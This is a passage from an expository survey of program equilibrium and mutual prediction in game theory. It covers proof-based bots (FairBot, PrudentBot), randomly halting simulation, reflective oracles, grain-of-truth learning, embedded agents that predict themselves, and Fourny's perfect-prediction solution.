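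The improved program, PrudentBot, therefore requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only if Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program cooperates, and an inconsistent Peano arithmetic could prove it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

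No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also show that the problem remains when the opponents are restricted to programs like FairBot, which act only on what they can prove about behaviour. If two such programs ever behave differently towards others of this kind, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

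The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A real FairBot has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that two FairBots still cooperate if each checks all proofs up to a sufficiently large length, but this could take an impractically long time. The programs also have to exchange code with perfect reliability. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network.

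### Simulation that stops at random

Simulating an opponent is often easier than proving things about it. In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018), a small change stops the simulations from going on forever. The program does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and copy its choice.

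When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end and is 1/ε runs long on average. The last run in the chain cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one it called, so both programs cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated game that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

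To see whether anyone could gain by submitting something else, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's average winnings are

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q)

When q rises by a small amount, the agent gains 3(1 − ε) and loses 1 per unit of increase. Cooperation is therefore the best reply whenever 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or ε ≤ 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives. The same comparison applies to a predictor that simulates the agent only some of the time. The prediction depends on the agent's policy with slope 1 − ε, which must be at least the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 1/3.

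A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. When ε is 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.03 on average, but two copies of the program playing each other need a chain of 100 runs on average.

The program also cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program cooperates, and the simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, either by chance or by copying. So if FairBot can prove that the simulating program cooperates, then the simulating program does cooperate. Löb's theorem requires this implication, so FairBot finds its proof. PrudentBot needs a slight change before it will cooperate, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates even with a constant defector. The changed PrudentBot has to accept an opponent that defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε.

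The method breaks down with three players. Each program then has two others to simulate, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average exceeds one, and the simulations may multiply without end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.02, the count is two. The program then simulates every player twice, once with the list starting at 0.4 and once with it starting at 0.02, as if these were two earlier rounds of a repeated game. A program whose list starts below ε simulates nobody, so the process always ends. The simulated programs have no information about how many rounds come after theirs, so they can't behave well in the simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and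 colleagues also prove that, without a shared list, programs that only simulate can't sustain some outcomes that programs can sustain by comparing code.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can predict each other correctly, but this seems impossible in Matching Pennies. In that game, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that correctly predicted each other, the loser would know that it could win by switching. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because it only answers questions about programs that don't consult the oracle.

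Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can also answer questions about programs that consult it. These programs can toss coins, and for now suppose that they always finish and output 0 or 1. The oracle takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p:

- If P(M outputs 1) > p, it answers yes.
- If P(M outputs 1) < p, it answers no.
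- If P(M outputs 1) = p, it may give either answer, and it may choose at random with any probabilities.

An oracle is reflective if it satisfies these conditions for every program and every fraction. The freedom in the last case lets it avoid the diagonal argument. Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

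- If 1 − r were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then r = 1 and 1 − r = 0, which is not above ½.
- If 1 − r were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then r = 0 and 1 − r = 1, which is not below ½.
- The only possibility left is r = ½. M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

No definite forecast about a contrapredictive agent such as M can come true once the agent learns it. A probabilistic forecast can come true, but only because the oracle never states the probability outright. If the oracle stated a probability of one half, M could output 1 with certainty and make the forecast false.

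The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses a fixed point. It starts with a guess at the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1, and then revises that guess. The three conditions above determine the new answers, except that a question exactly at its threshold allows any probability between 0 and 1. Each program's new probability comes from following it for one step, which may be a coin toss, a call to the oracle or an ordinary calculation. A guess that is one of its own allowed revisions gives a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a guess exists, because the allowed revisions have no gaps. For the program M, the oracle's required answer jumps from no to yes at ½, but the oracle may randomise at ½ with any probability, which fills the gap.

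An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and write u(0) and u(1) for the expected payoffs. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

which is above ½ exactly when act 1 is better. If act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, the scaled payoffs are 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375, and the oracle answers no. The agent takes act 0. The calculation of u can include other agents that consult the same oracle, and nobody has to simulate anybody.

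Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents play a game, their probabilities of choosing each act form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own act. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect because they follow CDT, so each treats the other's choice as fixed. They get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating, even though their predictions of each other are as good as they could be.

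Nobody could build this oracle, since no program can compute its answers. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, so the theory assumes that they agree on how their circular predictions of each other resolve.

### Learning about agents who are learning about you

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents know which game they are in and who else is playing. An agent that has to learn about the others starts with hypotheses about their policies, gives each a probability and updates on what it sees. Its beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to the policies the others actually follow. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every agent's beliefs meet this condition, agents who play a known game repeatedly end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

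This is hard to arrange. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example where it works, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each policy cooperates until some date or until the other player defects, then defects forever. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best reply is one of them. But if the agents also consider tit for tat possible, the best reply may be a policy that isn't on the list. Adding that policy changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may also be missing from the list. AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale, because it is too powerful to be in any of the worlds it considers.

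Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by taking as hypotheses everything that a program with coin tosses and a reflective oracle can do. They show that an agent can use the same oracle to average over all these hypotheses and find the best reply, so the best reply is itself one of the hypotheses. Some of these programs never produce an output, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to one output or another in a consistent way.

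They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is. The algorithm answers only the first k questions, with limited precision, and checks the answers by running the programs for k steps. It then extends the answers to k + 1 questions and backtracks if no extension is consistent.

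Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing Matching Pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. The loser could easily do better, but it never tries because it began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would earn it nothing from then on. Thompson sampling fixes this by having each agent pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

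Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper, which two of them had co-written, concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof for ordinary Bayesian agents in a known repeated game and extend the oracle to agents with more than two actions. All the strategies remain limit-computable, but they are still far from being programs that anyone could run.

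### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

Leike and colleagues' agents have hypotheses about everything except themselves. Meulemans and colleagues remove this exception by giving their agent hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which generates both what the agent sees and what it does. The agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else, and what it learns about either can change its beliefs about the other.

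Suppose such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In the universes it thinks likely, the two usually act alike, so its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. The agent follows EDT, and with the payoffs above it cooperates if

P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect) > 1/3

It doesn't need to read the other program's code. It can learn from experience how similar the two of them are.

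Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason for an agent to expect such similarities before it has any evidence. Their idealised agent gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, as AIXI does. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because their shared code has to appear only once. They prove that under this prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings.

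Two new kinds of equilibrium describe how these agents end up behaving. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's policy is the best reply given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. In an "embedded equilibrium", each policy is the best reply given how similar the agents really are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if every agent gives some probability to the true universe. They reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

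For the agents to have a grain of truth, they need a predictor that can reason about universes containing other agents that use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and call it the Reflective Universal Inductor. It replaces the reflective oracle but is the same kind of idealization.

The framework can represent Newcomb's predictor, since a universe can contain a machine that runs the agent's program and fills a box accordingly. The agent follows EDT, so it takes one box in the standard problem and both boxes when they are transparent. Neal's objection about predictors that rely on statistics also applies to this agent.

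The convergence theorem is also of limited help with Newcomb's problem, because it describes what happens after long experience, while Newcomb's agent chooses once. And accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate beliefs about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent that always two-boxes can predict its empty boxes perfectly and still be wrong about what one-boxing would bring.

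### Which consistent prediction comes true

Requiring agents to predict each other correctly often leaves several outcomes possible. Suppose two people who can't communicate want only to meet, and each must choose between the station and the museum. Both can go to the station, both can go to the museum, or each can toss a coin, and in every case their predictions of each other are correct. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Where the two people go therefore depends on which oracle they share, and the theory doesn't specify one.

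The designer of a program that acts on proofs chooses which outcome to aim for by choosing what the program tries to prove. This choice is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues list games with several attractive outcomes as an open problem, because programs like FairBot only turn these games into a negotiation over which outcome to prove.

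Programs that simulate or compare code face a similar choice even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As Oesterheld told Filan, one player can submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if the other player always cooperates, and otherwise defects. The first player then gets 3.4 on average and the other gets 1.8. The arrangement is unfair but stable, because the other player would get at most 1 by refusing. For Meulemans and colleagues' agents, the outcome can depend on initial beliefs, because a subjective equilibrium requires only that each agent's policy be best according to that agent's beliefs.

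Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, gets a single answer by also assuming that each player would have predicted the other correctly whatever the other had chosen, and that both know this. The method deletes every outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeats this with the outcomes that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where someone gets 0 and leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who cooperates is now sure of 3, so mutual defection is deleted too, leaving only mutual cooperation.

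Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But a causal decision theorist would reject the assumption, because it makes the other player's prediction vary with an act that can't influence it. The method also excludes randomising and games in which a player is indifferent between two outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the two people trying to meet. In some of the games it covers, it deletes every outcome.
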